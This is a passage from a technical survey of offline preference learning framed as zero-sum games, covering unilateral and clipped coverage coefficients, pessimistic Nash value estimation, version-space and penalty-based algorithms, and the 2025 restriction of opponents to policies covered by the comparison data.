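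C* can be much smaller than C². Suppose the data policy gives response A half the time and 500 other responses 0.1% of the time each, and A usually beats each of them. The winner's density ratio is 2 and C is 1,000, so C* is 2,000 while C² is a million. In 100,000 comparisons, each of the other responses is compared with A about 100 times, but any two of them are compared with each other only 0.2 times on average. These data are enough to check A against every other response, although most pairs of the other responses never appear. If one of the rare responses were the winner instead, C* would also be a million.

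Unilateral coverage still requires every response to appear in the data. If a response never appears, the data contain no comparison between it and the winner, so C* is infinite. With independent sampling from one data policy and finitely many responses, C* is finite exactly when C is. Comparing the winner with each of its rivals would satisfy unilateral coverage without covering every pair, but the developer would have to know the winner beforehand. In the three-response cycle, even this design must cover every pair, because the minimax winner gives all three responses and must be covered when paired with itself. All three coverage assumptions therefore coincide there.

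*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that C* is at least the number of actions available to either player. This is because the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible action of the opponent, and the data probabilities must add up to 1. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so C* is at least about 10⁴⁷. Unilateral coverage is a far weaker requirement than coverage of all pairs, but it is still unattainable for a language model unless the learner can generalize from one response to another.

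### One pessimistic estimate for each player

Cui and Du use an algorithm they call Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration to show that unilateral coverage is enough.

1. Estimate the payoff r̂(a, b) of every pair of actions, with a margin Γ(a, b) that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the pair appears.
2. Subtract the margins to get a table that understates the row player's payoffs. Solve this table as a game and keep only the row player's policy, μ̂.
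3. Add the margins to get a table that overstates the payoffs, which is the pessimistic view for the column player. Solve this table and keep only the column player's policy, ν̂.

For a longer game, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, adding the estimated value of the next situation to each payoff. Each resulting payoff table is an ordinary zero-sum game, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

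The guarantee for the row player follows the inequality for one decision-maker, with a minimum over opponents added. Let v be the value of the true game, L = r̂ − Γ the row player's pessimistic table, and L(μ, ν) and Γ(μ, ν) the averages when the players use μ and ν. Then

1. The worst true payoff of μ̂ is at least min over ν of L(μ̂, ν), because L never overstates a payoff.
2. This is at least min over ν of L(μ*, ν), because μ̂ has the best worst case in L.
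3. This is at least min over ν of [r(μ*, ν) − 2Γ(μ*, ν)], by the definition of the margins.
4. This is at least v − 2 · max over ν of Γ(μ*, ν), because μ* guarantees v against any opponent.

Only margins for μ* survive, but the opponent ν can still be any policy. The same argument for the column player leaves the margins of ν* against every μ. Adding the two results bounds the duality gap by

2 · max over ν of Γ(μ*, ν) + 2 · max over μ of Γ(μ, ν*).

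With pessimism, the data need not cover the learner's own policy, since μ̂ no longer appears, but it must still cover the opponents.

In a preference game, both players face the same table from opposite sides, so one pessimistic calculation serves both, and work from 2024 adapts the method to learned preference functions. Cui and Du instead treat every situation and pair of actions separately. With S situations, their best bound on the gap is of order

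√(C* · S · A · B · H³ / n),

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that n is at least of order C*SABH⁴. Their simpler version has H⁵ in place of H³. The improved version takes account of how variable the outcomes are, and it uses part of the data to get a rough estimate of each situation's value before refining it. A known lower bound for one decision-maker shows that the dependence on C*, S and H is the best possible, but Cui and Du left open whether the factor AB is necessary.

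This bound counts each prompt as a separate situation, so S is very large for a language model. Zhong and colleagues assume that payoffs are linear in known features, so a comparison reduces uncertainty about every pair with similar features. They bound the gap by a multiple of the *relative uncertainty*, which is the largest expected uncertainty over pairings of an equilibrium policy with an arbitrary opponent.

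If every pair has its own feature, relative uncertainty depends only on how often certain pairs appear in the data. In the game with equilibrium (a₂, b₂), these are the five pairs, out of nine, that include a₂ or b₂, and they form a cross in the table. If the rarest of the five appears m times, the relative uncertainty is 1/√(1 + m), so 99 appearances give 0.1.

### In what sense unilateral coverage is necessary

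Both groups describe their condition as necessary and sufficient. Zhong and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is some game and dataset on which the expected gap is at least a constant fraction of the relative uncertainty. Cui and Du reply that this result shows no algorithm can learn every game without unilateral coverage, but does not show that every weaker assumption fails. Their own theorem is meant to show that too, using a case where only one pair is missing from unilateral coverage.

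Cui and Du's theorem shows that no algorithm can succeed on every game in the class, but it doesn't rule out success on many of them. They also acknowledge in a footnote that other minimal assumptions, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, may allow learning.

Unilateral coverage is unnecessary in some games. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a₁ gives the row player a payoff of 1 against both b₁ and b₂. The data contain many examples of both pairs and none with a₂. Unilateral coverage fails for every equilibrium, because covering any of them requires data on a₂. But the learner can still identify (a₁, b₁) as an equilibrium, because the row player already has the highest possible payoff and the column player cannot reduce it by switching to b₂.

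This exception does not apply to a preference game, where the value is always an even match. A response missing from the data might therefore beat the learner's policy every time. Only a restriction on the candidate functions, such as the one that linked all three margins in the earlier cycle, can rule this out.

Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, obtain a bound that adapts to the game. For each pair of policies, they use a version space to find the highest and lowest values consistent with the data. They score each pair by the most a player could gain by switching policy, using the highest plausible value after the switch and the lowest plausible value before it. This score never understates the true gain, and the algorithm returns the pair with the lowest score.

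Their theorem compares the result with any candidate pair π, such as an equilibrium. If the candidate functions include the truth, the gap of the learned pair exceeds the gap of π by at most

max over players of min over π̃ of [Δ(π̃) + Δ(π) + s(π̃)].

Here π̃ is a pair in which the player in question switches policy and the opponent does not. (Zhang, Bai and Jiang define the gap as the largest gain available to one player, where the duality gap adds up the gains of both.) The terms have the following meanings:

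- Δ(π) is the width of the interval of plausible values for π, so it is small if the data cover π well.
- Δ(π̃) is the same width after the switch.
- s(π̃) is the amount by which the highest plausible value of π̃ falls short of the highest plausible value of any switch.

Because the bound takes a minimum over switches, one suitable switch for each player is enough, whereas unilateral coverage requires a small Δ for every switch. If π̃ is the switch with the highest plausible value, s(π̃) is zero and only that switch needs good coverage. If the data cover that switch badly, one with a slightly lower plausible value but better coverage may give a smaller total.

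The saving doesn't allow a developer to leave out other switches altogether. If a switch has no data and the candidate functions are unrestricted, its highest plausible value is the maximum payoff. It then becomes the most attractive switch, and every other switch has a large s. The bound does allow less data on switches that are clearly bad.

Zhang, Bai and Jiang illustrate this with the following game:

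| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the row player wants high payoffs. In the paper, the column player wants high payoffs, but then (a₁, b₁) would not be an equilibrium. The data contain (a₁, b₁) with probability p₁ and each of the other four pairs in the cross with a much smaller probability p₂. To guarantee a gap of at most g, the unilateral bound requires on the order of 1/(p₂g²) samples. The new bound requires only the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁g²).

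With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and g = 0.01, the unilateral bound is ten million samples and the new one is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The new bound is smaller because every switch from equilibrium lowers the switching player's payoff by 0.25, so a rough estimate from a few appearances of each pair is enough to reject the switches. Even 20,000 may be more than necessary, because a learner that has ruled out every profitable switch from (a₁, b₁) has found an exact equilibrium.

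A small payoff difference would remove most of this advantage. If switching to a₂ lowered the row player's payoff by only 0.01, the learner would have to estimate the payoff of a₂ almost as precisely as the equilibrium payoff. The algorithm also needs to evaluate every policy in the class, so the theorem describes how much can be learned from a dataset but doesn't provide a practical training method.

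### Fewer samples under unilateral coverage

Yan and colleagues answered the question Cui and Du had left open about the factor AB by replacing it with A + B, for games that continue indefinitely but give less weight to later payoffs. Their algorithm also keeps one pessimistic table per player. The improvement comes mainly from a sharper proof, which avoids dividing the data among the steps of the game. They report that Cui and Du independently reached A + B in a second paper, although the number of samples that result requires grows faster with the length of the game.

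Yan and colleagues also reduce the coefficient itself. In C*, a pair of actions that the equilibrium uses all the time must be correspondingly common in the data. But a learner only needs enough examples to estimate each payoff, however often the players will use it. The *clipped* coefficient therefore caps each numerator in C* at 1/(S(A + B)). The number of samples that guarantees a gap of order g is then of order

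C*_clipped · S · (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³g²),

where 1/(1 − γ) measures how far into the future payoffs matter.

Suppose there is a single situation in which each player has 1,000 actions, and at equilibrium each player always chooses one particular action. The relevant cross has 1,999 pairs, and the data contain each of them equally often. C* is then 1,999, while the clipped coefficient is about 1. For a gap of 0.1, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of the game, the formula of Cui and Du gives about 200 billion samples. The formula of Yan and colleagues gives 200,000, or about 100 for each pair in the cross. The dataset is the same in both calculations, so most of the samples that unilateral coverage seemed to require under the earlier formula were due to the analysis.

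A matching lower bound shows that the new formula is optimal up to logarithmic factors, again in the worst case over games with a given coefficient. Yan and colleagues explain why bounds for particular games are harder to obtain than with one decision-maker. Such bounds often rely on a unique optimal policy or a clear margin between the best action and the others. A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and when an equilibrium mixes several actions, those actions all do equally well against it, so there is no margin between them.

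### Learning from equilibrium play without payoffs

A learner that sees how expert players behave, but not what payoffs they receive, needs even broader coverage. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, known as imitation learning, for experts who play an equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that the data must cover every situation that a best response to the equilibrium can reach, but not whether this coverage was enough.

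Freihaut and colleagues prove that covering the equilibrium is not enough, using a game with three states. In the first state, player 2 alone chooses whether to go to a state with no reward or to a variant of matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to be unpredictable. The variant has a value of 1 to player 1, so an expert player 2 never chooses it, and no best response to player 1's equilibrium policy includes it. The data therefore contain no examples of how player 1 should play matching pennies. An opponent can choose that state and exploit the learner, although the same choice would lose against an expert player 1.

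Over H steps, any algorithm has an expected gap of at least (H − 1)/60 in this construction, no matter how much data it has. The coefficient that determines whether imitation is possible must therefore cover best responses to any policy, because the learner might end up with any policy. If this coefficient is K, some games require at least order K/g² demonstrations to reach a gap of g. Copying the experts achieves this gap with order K²/g² demonstrations, up to factors that depend on the size of the game.

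Unilateral coverage would prevent this failure if the data included payoffs, because it requires data on player 1's equilibrium policy against an opponent who moves to matching pennies. The example also depends on an opponent who can lead the learner into an unfamiliar situation, which can't happen when each player gives one response to one prompt. In such a game, a learner that saw enough responses from a minimax winner could copy their frequencies and nearly tie with every opponent. But the policy that wrote the responses in human comparison data is usually not a minimax winner, so the learner has to infer one from the annotators' choices.

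## 2024: pessimistic estimators for general preferences

Cui and Du's algorithm estimates the payoff of every pair of actions separately, so it learns nothing about a response that annotators never compared. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead applied pessimism to a class of candidate preference functions, which lets the learner generalize from some responses to others. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. Their offline algorithms still need unilateral coverage.

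### A game with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers usually keep a language model close to the model from which preference training started. One reason is that a preference model trained on the starting model's responses may be accurate only for similar responses. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over responses a from π. In the game that Ye and colleagues study, each player pays a penalty of β times its own divergence:

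J(π, π′) = ℓ*(π, π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The learner chooses π to make J large and the opponent chooses π′ to make it small. Swapping the players flips the sign of J, so the value of the game is still zero. If β is positive, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy in it. This policy, π*, is the regularized minimax winner. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, and A beats B by 1/3. Then π* gives A 97% of the time if β is 0.1 and 58% of the time if β is 1. (Ye and colleagues use win probabilities as payoffs. Converting them to the ℓ scale doubles both the payoffs and the penalty.)

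The duality gap of this game uses J in place of ℓ*, so it gives a weaker guarantee. If the regularized gap is g, an opponent π can still beat the learner by up to g/2 + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) in actual preferences. For example, an opponent that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.1% has a KL divergence of 6.9 from π_ref. With β = 0.1, this opponent could have an advantage of up to 0.69 even if the regularized gap is zero.

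The first version of the paper used a different payoff, the log-odds log(P/(1 − P)) of a win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in rewards, so the game splits into two reward-maximization problems, one for each player, and standard RLHF is a special case. But log-odds exaggerate lopsided comparisons, which can change the winner. In a cycle where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the unregularized winner outputs C 67% of the time with ℓ as the payoff and 73% with log-odds. Log-odds also weaken the theorem. If win probabilities can reach 99%, log-odds make the range of payoffs about nine times as wide but the bound on the gap about 200 times as large.

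### Two ways to be pessimistic

The learner starts with a finite class of N candidate functions that contains ℓ*. It fits ℓ̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate that gives the highest probability to the annotators' choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of (ℓ̂ − ℓ*)² over the n recorded pairs is at most R²/2, where R² is 8 log(N/δ) with the paper's constants. This bound is of the same order as the one for least squares.

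The main algorithm then keeps every candidate ℓ for which the sum of (ℓ − ℓ̂)² over the recorded pairs is also at most R²/2. This version space V contains ℓ* with high probability. Let J_V(π, π′) be the lowest value that J takes when ℓ* is replaced by any function in V. The learner returns the policy π̂ with the best worst case:

π̂ maximizes, over π, the minimum over π′ of J_V(π, π′).

In effect, the opponent chooses both a policy and the preference function, as long as that function fits the data.

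The other algorithm keeps only ℓ̂ and subtracts a penalty R · Γ(x, a, b) from its prediction for each pair, where

Γ(x, a, b) = max over ℓ of |ℓ(x, a, b) − ℓ̂(x, a, b)| / √(λ + sum over recorded pairs of (ℓ − ℓ̂)²).

The constant λ is of order log(N/δ) and prevents division by zero. Γ is large if some candidate fits the data almost as well as ℓ̂ but makes a very different prediction for this pair. If a candidate's predictions for different pairs can be unrelated, Γ is about 1/√m for a pair that annotators have compared m times.

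For example, suppose β is zero and there are only two responses. Annotators have compared A with B 80 times and chosen A 48 times, so ℓ̂ estimates A's margin over B as 0.2. The true margin is 1/3. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of about 0.3 at 95% confidence, so the plausible margins run from −0.1 to 0.5. If the learner gives B with probability w, an opponent that always gives B could win by up to 0.1(1 − w), and one that always gives A could win by up to 0.5w. The pessimistic learner minimizes the larger of these by choosing w = 1/6, so it gives A five times in six. A penalty of 0.3 on the comparison leads to the same policy.

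Under the true preferences, "always A" beats this policy by 1/18, or about 0.056, so the policy's duality gap is 0.11. A learner that used ℓ̂ without pessimism would always give A and have a gap of zero. The pessimistic learner sometimes gives B because B at least ties with itself. For the same reason, it can put probability on responses that never appear in the data, a problem that 2025 work addresses.

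### The learner's loss in five terms

The learner's loss is J(π*, π*) − J(π̂, π†), where π† is the opponent that truly does best against π̂. By symmetry, the duality gap is twice this loss. The proof also uses the worst opponents under J_V, which are π̃ for π* and π̃′ for π̂. Adding and subtracting the values of J and J_V at these policies splits the loss into five terms. The last column gives their values in the example, where π* is "always A", π̃ is "always B" and π† is "always A".

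| Term | Sign and reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| J(π*, π*) − J(π*, π̃) | Not positive, because no opponent beats π* at equilibrium | −0.333 |
| J(π*, π̃) − J_V(π*, π̃) | Can be positive: the estimation error on π* against π̃ | 0.433 |
| J_V(π*, π̃) − J_V(π̂, π̃′) | Not positive, because π̂ has the best worst case under J_V (the saddle-point argument) | −0.017 |
| J_V(π̂, π̃′) − J_V(π̂, π†) | Not positive, because π̃′ is the best response to π̂ under J_V | 0 |
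| J_V(π̂, π†) − J(π̂, π†) | Not positive, because J_V never exceeds J if V contains ℓ* (pessimism) | −0.028 |

The terms add up to the true loss of 0.056. The theorem's proof drops the four terms that are never positive and keeps the estimation error, which gives a bound of 0.433 in this example.

As in Cui and Du's proof, the learner's own policy drops out but the opponent π̃ does not. π̃ depends on which responses are good and which are uncertain. In the example, "always B" is a poor opponent because A beats B two times in three, but it is the worst case under J_V because the data do not rule out that B wins. In general, π̃ puts more weight on responses that have fewer comparisons with π*. A developer cannot tell in advance which responses those will be, so the proof requires coverage of π* paired with every opponent.

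### The coverage coefficients and the rate

For the version space, Ye and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 4R√(C_V/n), where

C_V = max over π′ and ℓ of (average of ℓ(x, π*, π′) − ℓ̂(x, π*, π′))² / (average over data pairs of (ℓ − ℓ̂)²).

The numerator measures how much a candidate can differ from ℓ̂ on π* against some opponent, and the denominator measures how much the two differ on the data. Bounding the estimation error takes three steps.

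1. Both ℓ* and the function that attains J_V(π*, π̃) belong to V. The sum of each one's squared differences from ℓ̂ over the n recorded pairs is therefore at most R²/2.
2. A Chernoff bound, a standard result on averages of random samples, shows that n times the average squared difference under the data distribution is at most of order R² too.
3. The coefficient C_V converts this into a bound on their disagreement about π* against π̃.

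The limit R² does not grow with n, so the average squared difference shrinks as 1/n and the disagreement as 1/√n. None of the three steps or five terms uses the KL penalty, so the same proof works with β = 0. Work from 2026 uses the penalty and obtains a faster rate.

The theorem for the other algorithm has the same form but a larger coefficient, because that algorithm chooses the worst candidate ℓ separately for each prompt. As with D², each of these candidates can be wrong about only one prompt, so with K equally common and unrelated prompts the coefficient can be K times larger. If the worst candidate also varies between response pairs, the coefficient becomes the average of D² over pairs from π* and an opponent, the form of unilateral coverage that Zhang and colleagues use.

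The penalty-based theorem has the advantage of subtracting β · KL(π* ‖ π̂), averaged over prompts, from the bound. Since the loss cannot be negative, this averaged divergence is at most the rest of the bound divided by β. For example, if the rest is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses then differ by at most about seven percentage points on average.

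### Unilateral coverage when both responses come from one policy

When both responses come from π_data, the unilateral coefficient takes the form

C_uni = max over x, a, b and π of [π*(a | x)/π_data(a | x)] · [π(b | x)/π_data(b | x)],

where π is any policy in the class. It is an upper bound on C_V. Let C be the all-policy coefficient, the largest single ratio of this kind. If the class contains π*, then

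C ≤ C_uni ≤ C².

The upper bound holds because π* and π both belong to the class, so each ratio is at most C. For the lower bound, the second ratio equals C for some prompt x, response b and policy π. The probabilities at x add up to 1 under both π* and π_data, so the first ratio must be at least 1 for some response a. The product for this a and b is therefore at least C.

Either bound can hold with equality. If π* equals the data policy, the first ratio is always 1 and C_uni = C. If π* always gives the rarest response in the data and opponents are unrestricted, C_uni = C².

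The inequality also holds when C is infinite. Therefore, if coverage is measured by density ratios, unilateral coverage fails whenever all-policy coverage fails, whether or not the policy class is restricted.

The weaker condition can reduce the number of comparisons needed. The bound 2Cε requires a number proportional to C², while the pessimistic bound requires a number proportional to C_uni, which can be as small as C. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and C = 1,000, the earlier calculation gave 7.4 billion comparisons for a gap of 0.1. Replacing C² with C reduces this to 7.4 million, but the constants in the theorem of Ye and colleagues raise it to about 940 million. This is still fewer than 7.4 billion, but it requires C_uni to be close to C. If C_uni is C², the larger constants make the pessimistic guarantee worse than the earlier one.

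The lower bound still holds if we use the average ratio instead of the largest. At every prompt, the ratio of π* to the data policy, averaged over responses from π*, is at least 1, so the coefficient for an opponent paired with π* is never smaller than the opponent's own coefficient C^π. The upper bound can fail when there are several prompts, because the average of a product can exceed the product of the averages.

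### When a weaker form of coverage is enough

Restricting the opponents can keep both coefficients small. If every policy in the class has a density ratio of at most 10, C_uni is at most 100 however many responses there are, although the guarantee then doesn't cover opponents outside the class. Ye and colleagues require only that policies in the class have the same support as π_ref. If π_ref is also the data policy and the number of responses is finite, C is finite, but it can still be very large because a policy in the class can put nearly all of its probability on the rarest response.

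With prior knowledge about preferences, one of the two conditions can hold while the other fails. Suppose the learner knows that A and B always beat D and E, but doesn't know the margin between A and B or between D and E. The data contain only A and B, half the time each. Every candidate function gives the same preferences for A and B against D and E, so the learner only needs the margin between A and B, which it can estimate from the data. If A is the winner, D² is at most 2 for A against any opponent, but infinite for D against E. The learner can therefore find the winner without any data on D or E, even though all-policy coverage fails in both its density-ratio and D² forms. This works only because A beats D and E under every candidate function.

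A refined theorem by Ye and colleagues lets the bound use a different opponent. For the version-space algorithm, the loss is at most

min over π′ of [4R√(C(π′)/n) + J_V(π*, π′) − J_V(π*, π̃)],

where C(π′) is the ratio in C_V for the single opponent π′. The difference between the two J_V terms is the price of replacing π̃ with an opponent that the data cover better. As with the similar bound of Zhang, Bai and Jiang, an untested response usually makes this price high, because J_V allows it to beat π* every time.

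The KL penalty can reduce how much using π_ref as the opponent in the theorem adds to the bound. Suppose all responses truly tie, the data policy is π_ref, and it gives one response, b, only one time in a million, so b is effectively untested. The data show precisely that the other responses tie. Without a penalty, π̃ always gives b and J_V is −1. With β = 0.1, the opponent's penalty for always giving b exceeds any possible gain, so π̃ gives b only about 2% of the time and J_V is −0.002. Using π_ref as the opponent then adds only 0.002 to the bound.

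The loss rises to 0.31 if β is 0.05. It also depends on the total probability that the reference policy gives to untested responses. If that total is 1%, the loss is 0.53 even with β = 0.1. Almost every long response from a language model is new, so untested responses make up nearly all of its probability unless the preference function can generalize to them.

### The computational objection

Zhang and colleagues object that pessimistic methods require developers to tune uncertainty terms or solve additional optimization problems. With a neural network, finding J_V for even one pair of policies means training another network that fits the recorded comparisons but predicts the worst possible result for the learner. The algorithm has to repeat this search inside a maximization over the learner's policy and a minimization over the opponent's.

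The version space V can also be too large to be useful. Two preference functions differ by at most 2 on any pair, so the sum of their squared differences over n pairs is at most 4n. The paper limits this sum to R²/2, which equals 4 log(N/δ), so V excludes no function until n exceeds log(N/δ). For the network with a billion 16-bit parameters considered earlier, that is about 11 billion comparisons. A developer would have to choose a smaller R by judgement. If R is too small, V may not contain ℓ*, and the pessimism argument fails. A larger R makes the learner hedge more than it needs to.

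Subtracting a penalty avoids the search over V for each pair of policies, but the learner still has to compute Γ. Ye and colleagues give a convenient formula for Γ when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The penalty then depends on the difference between the two responses' features, and it is large if the recorded pairs seldom differ in the same way. For example, if the recorded pairs often differ in length but rarely in tone, a pair that differs in tone gets a large penalty. The formula assumes that a reward exists, so it does not apply to cyclic preferences.

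For other models, Ye and colleagues suggest that penalties may be easier to approximate than version spaces, and they cite work that trains an ensemble of reward models, whose disagreement can serve as the penalty. But models trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction about a response outside that data. The penalty is then too small, and the theorem does not apply.

The penalty also removes the skew-symmetry that simplifies training. In the example with 80 comparisons, the penalized payoff is −0.1 for A against B and −0.5 for B against A, so the two no longer sum to zero. Swamy and colleagues' method of training one policy against itself relies on that symmetry, so a pessimistic learner has to train a separate opponent. This matters for large models because they already take up a lot of memory during training. Gao and colleagues point out that the standard algorithm,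 proximal policy optimization, keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, a reward model and a model that predicts future reward. They fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters using their own simpler algorithm, REBEL, but REBEL has no explicit pessimism and its guarantee for general preferences relies on all-policy coverage.

Ye and colleagues tested only their online algorithm, which requests new comparisons during training, so their experiments do not show how well the offline algorithms work. The offline theorem influenced how they built the preference model that stood in for human annotators. They trained it on about 700,000 comparisons and, citing the theorem and earlier practice, used more than one pair from prompts with more than two responses. Using all six pairs from four responses, for example, makes the estimates more accurate for responses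 in the dataset, but it adds no new responses, so it does not help with an opponent whose responses are missing.

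## 2025: limiting the opponent to responses the data cover

Unilateral coverage is unattainable for a language model unless the learner can generalize to unseen responses, and covering a minimax winner alone is not enough. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) responded by keeping pessimism but requiring the learner to perform well only against opponents that the data cover.

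### How one unseen response changes the pessimistic policy

Their motivating example has one prompt and three responses. The data show beyond doubt that y₁ always beats y₂, but they contain no comparison with y₃. The set P of plausible preference functions therefore allows any margin between y₃ and the other two. There is no KL penalty. If the learner gives the responses with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, its worst results on the ℓ scale are

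- −(w₂ + w₃) against "always y₁", if y₁ always beats y₃,
- w₁ − w₃ against "always y₂", if y₂ always beats y₃,
- −(w₁ + w₂) against "always y₃", if y₃ always wins.

The first result equals −(1 − w₁) and the third equals −(1 − w₃). Since w₁ + w₃ is at most 1, at least one of these results is −1/2 or lower. The learner can guarantee −1/2 only by choosing w₁ = w₃ = 1/2, and the opponent can't lower this by mixing responses. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the unseen response half the time, and its guaranteed win rate is only 1/4.

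If y₁ in fact beats y₃ with probability γ, "always y₁" beats this hedged policy with probability 1/4 + γ/2, which can be as high as 3/4. (The paper prints 1/2 + γ/2, but half the time both policies give y₁ and tie.)

More unseen responses make the problem worse. If there are 99 of them, the same calculation gives y₁ and each unseen response a probability of 1%. The guaranteed win rate falls to 0.5%. If all 99 are bad, "always y₁" beats the pessimistic policy 99.5% of the time.

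Pessimism over rewards avoids this. Suppose y₁ has a reward of 2, y₂ has a reward of 0, and the reward of y₃ could be anything from −5 to 5. The lowest plausible average reward of a policy is 2w₁ − 5w₃, so a learner that maximizes it always gives y₁. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar effect in practice. Policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did well without a KL penalty, even far from the reference policy, while policies trained the same way on an ordinary reward model exploited its errors.

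The difference arises because the opponent can give y₃ even when the learner avoids it. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to non-transitive preferences, but the hedge depends on only two possibilities, that y₃ beats both other responses or loses to both, and a reward can represent either.

### The covered policy set

The remedy is to let the opponent choose only from a set of covered policies. The paper defines this set in win probabilities, p = (1 + ℓ)/2, and with a constant that it calls C. The constant is K here, because C already denotes the largest density ratio. For any two policies π and π′ in the set, and any two plausible functions p₁ and p₂,

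E over (π, π′) of (p₁ − p₂)² ≤ K · E over data pairs of (p₁ − p₂)².

If two plausible functions nearly agree on the data, they must also nearly agree when covered policies play each other. Every policy with a density ratio of at most √K is covered, by the same change of measure as in the all-policy bound. With K = 100, for example, a policy is covered if it makes no response more than ten times as likely as the data policy does.

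The set can also include policies that give unseen responses, if the plausible functions link those responses to seen ones. In the earlier cycle where all three margins equal an unknown t, K = 2 is enough for the set to include every policy, although one of the responses never appears in the data.

The condition applies to pairs of policies, so more than one set can satisfy it. A set containing only the policy "always y₃" would satisfy it, because a response ties with itself under every plausible function. The set should therefore also contain the data policy, as Gupta and colleagues assume. If K is at least 1, the policies with a density ratio of at most √K form a valid set.

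The restricted pessimistic Nash policy π̂ is the policy with the best worst case against these opponents:

π̂ maximizes, over all π, the minimum of p(π, π′) over covered π′ and plausible p.

The restriction applies only to the opponent. The learner may still give any response.

In the example, a covered opponent never gives y₃, so only the results −(1 − w₁) and w₁ − w₃ remain. For the policy "always y₁", these are 0 and 1, and every other policy could lose to it. Therefore π̂ always gives y₁, and its guaranteed win rate against covered opponents is 1/2.

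### Proving the guarantee

The lemma assumes that the true function p* is in P and that any two functions in P differ by at most ε_P on average over data pairs. (The paper writes ε, which here already denotes the error of ℓ̂.) Then for every covered policy π,

p*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Kε_P).

The proof compares π̂ with π°, a covered policy that no covered opponent beats under p*. Such a policy exists by the minimax theorem, because a mixture of two covered policies is also covered.

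1. The true win rate p*(π̂, π) is at least the minimum of p(π̂, π′) over covered π′ and plausible p, since π is covered and p* is plausible.
2. This is at least the same minimum for π°, because π̂ has the best worst case. Let π̃ and p̃ be the opponent and the preference function that attain the minimum for π°.
3. The value p̃(π°, π̃) is at least p*(π°, π̃) minus the average of |p̃ − p*| on pairs from π° and π̃. The first term is at least 1/2, because no covered opponent beats π°.
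4. The average error is at most the square root of the average squared error. Both π° and π̃ are covered, so this is at most √(K · average of (p̃ − p*)² over data pairs).
5. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the squared difference is never larger than the difference itself. The average in step 4 is therefore at most ε_P.

This gives 1/2 − √(Kε_P), which is slightly stronger than the lemma. Gupta and colleagues derive the lemma using the Hellinger distance between the two predictions, which adds the factor of 2. Their proof also omits the KL penalty that appears in their definition of π̂. Including it lowers the guarantee by at most β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

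With K = 100, the lemma guarantees a win rate of 45% only if ε_P is at most about six in a million. This limit is so small because step 5 allows for the worst case, in which plausible functions agree on almost all data pairs and disagree completely on a few. If they instead disagree by the same amount on every pair, step 4 gives the same guarantee with a disagreement of 0.005.

On the ℓ scale, step 4 bounds the restricted duality gap, which is twice the advantage of the best covered opponent. The bound is 2√K times the root mean squared disagreement between plausible functions, so it has the same form as 2Cε, with √K in place of C. A learner could get this guarantee without pessimism by solving the learned game within the covered set. Pessimism matters because π̂ can lie outside the set, and a learner without pessimism might then switch to an uncovered response that ℓ̂ overrates.

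### Which opponents should count

The two solutions of the example have the following full duality gaps, where every opponent counts:

| Policy | If y₃ always loses | If y₃ always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Half y₁, half y₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Always y₁ | 0 | 2 |

The hedged policy has the smaller worst-case gap, so it is the right answer if we count every opponent. The restricted guarantee for "always y₁" holds in both columns only because it excludes an opponent that gives y₃.

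The full goal is appealing because a developer does not have to say in advance which opponents matter. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) motivates its training method by the Nash policy's guaranteed win rate of 50% against any competitor. The restricted guarantee can be much easier to meet. If annotators saw only weak responses, a policy could match every covered opponent and still lose to another developer's model almost every time.

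A developer must also choose K before training. A larger K allows more opponents but weakens the guarantee in proportion to √K. Pessimism over rewards does not require this choice, because its guarantee applies to all comparison policies at once.

The argument for the restricted goal is that the full goal can deliver little. Suppose y₃ beats y₁ with certainty in a fraction q of the situations a developer might face, and otherwise always loses. The average full gap of "always y₁" is then 2q, which is smaller than the hedged policy's gap whenever q is below 1/2. Most unseen strings are gibberish, so q would be tiny for a typical one. The strongest opponent can pick the best unseen string, which may well beat y₁, but when there are many such strings, hedging offers almost no protection against it. With 99 unseen responses, hedging raises the guaranteed win rate from 0 to 0.5%, at the risk of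 losing nearly every comparison to a response that the data already show to be good. If preference functions are unrestricted, that gain is too small to justify the risk for a language model, so the restricted goal seems the better choice.

Papers that keep the full gap often limit the opponent too, but only slightly. Like Ye and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues exclude only responses the reference policy can never give, and a language model gives nearly every string positive probability.

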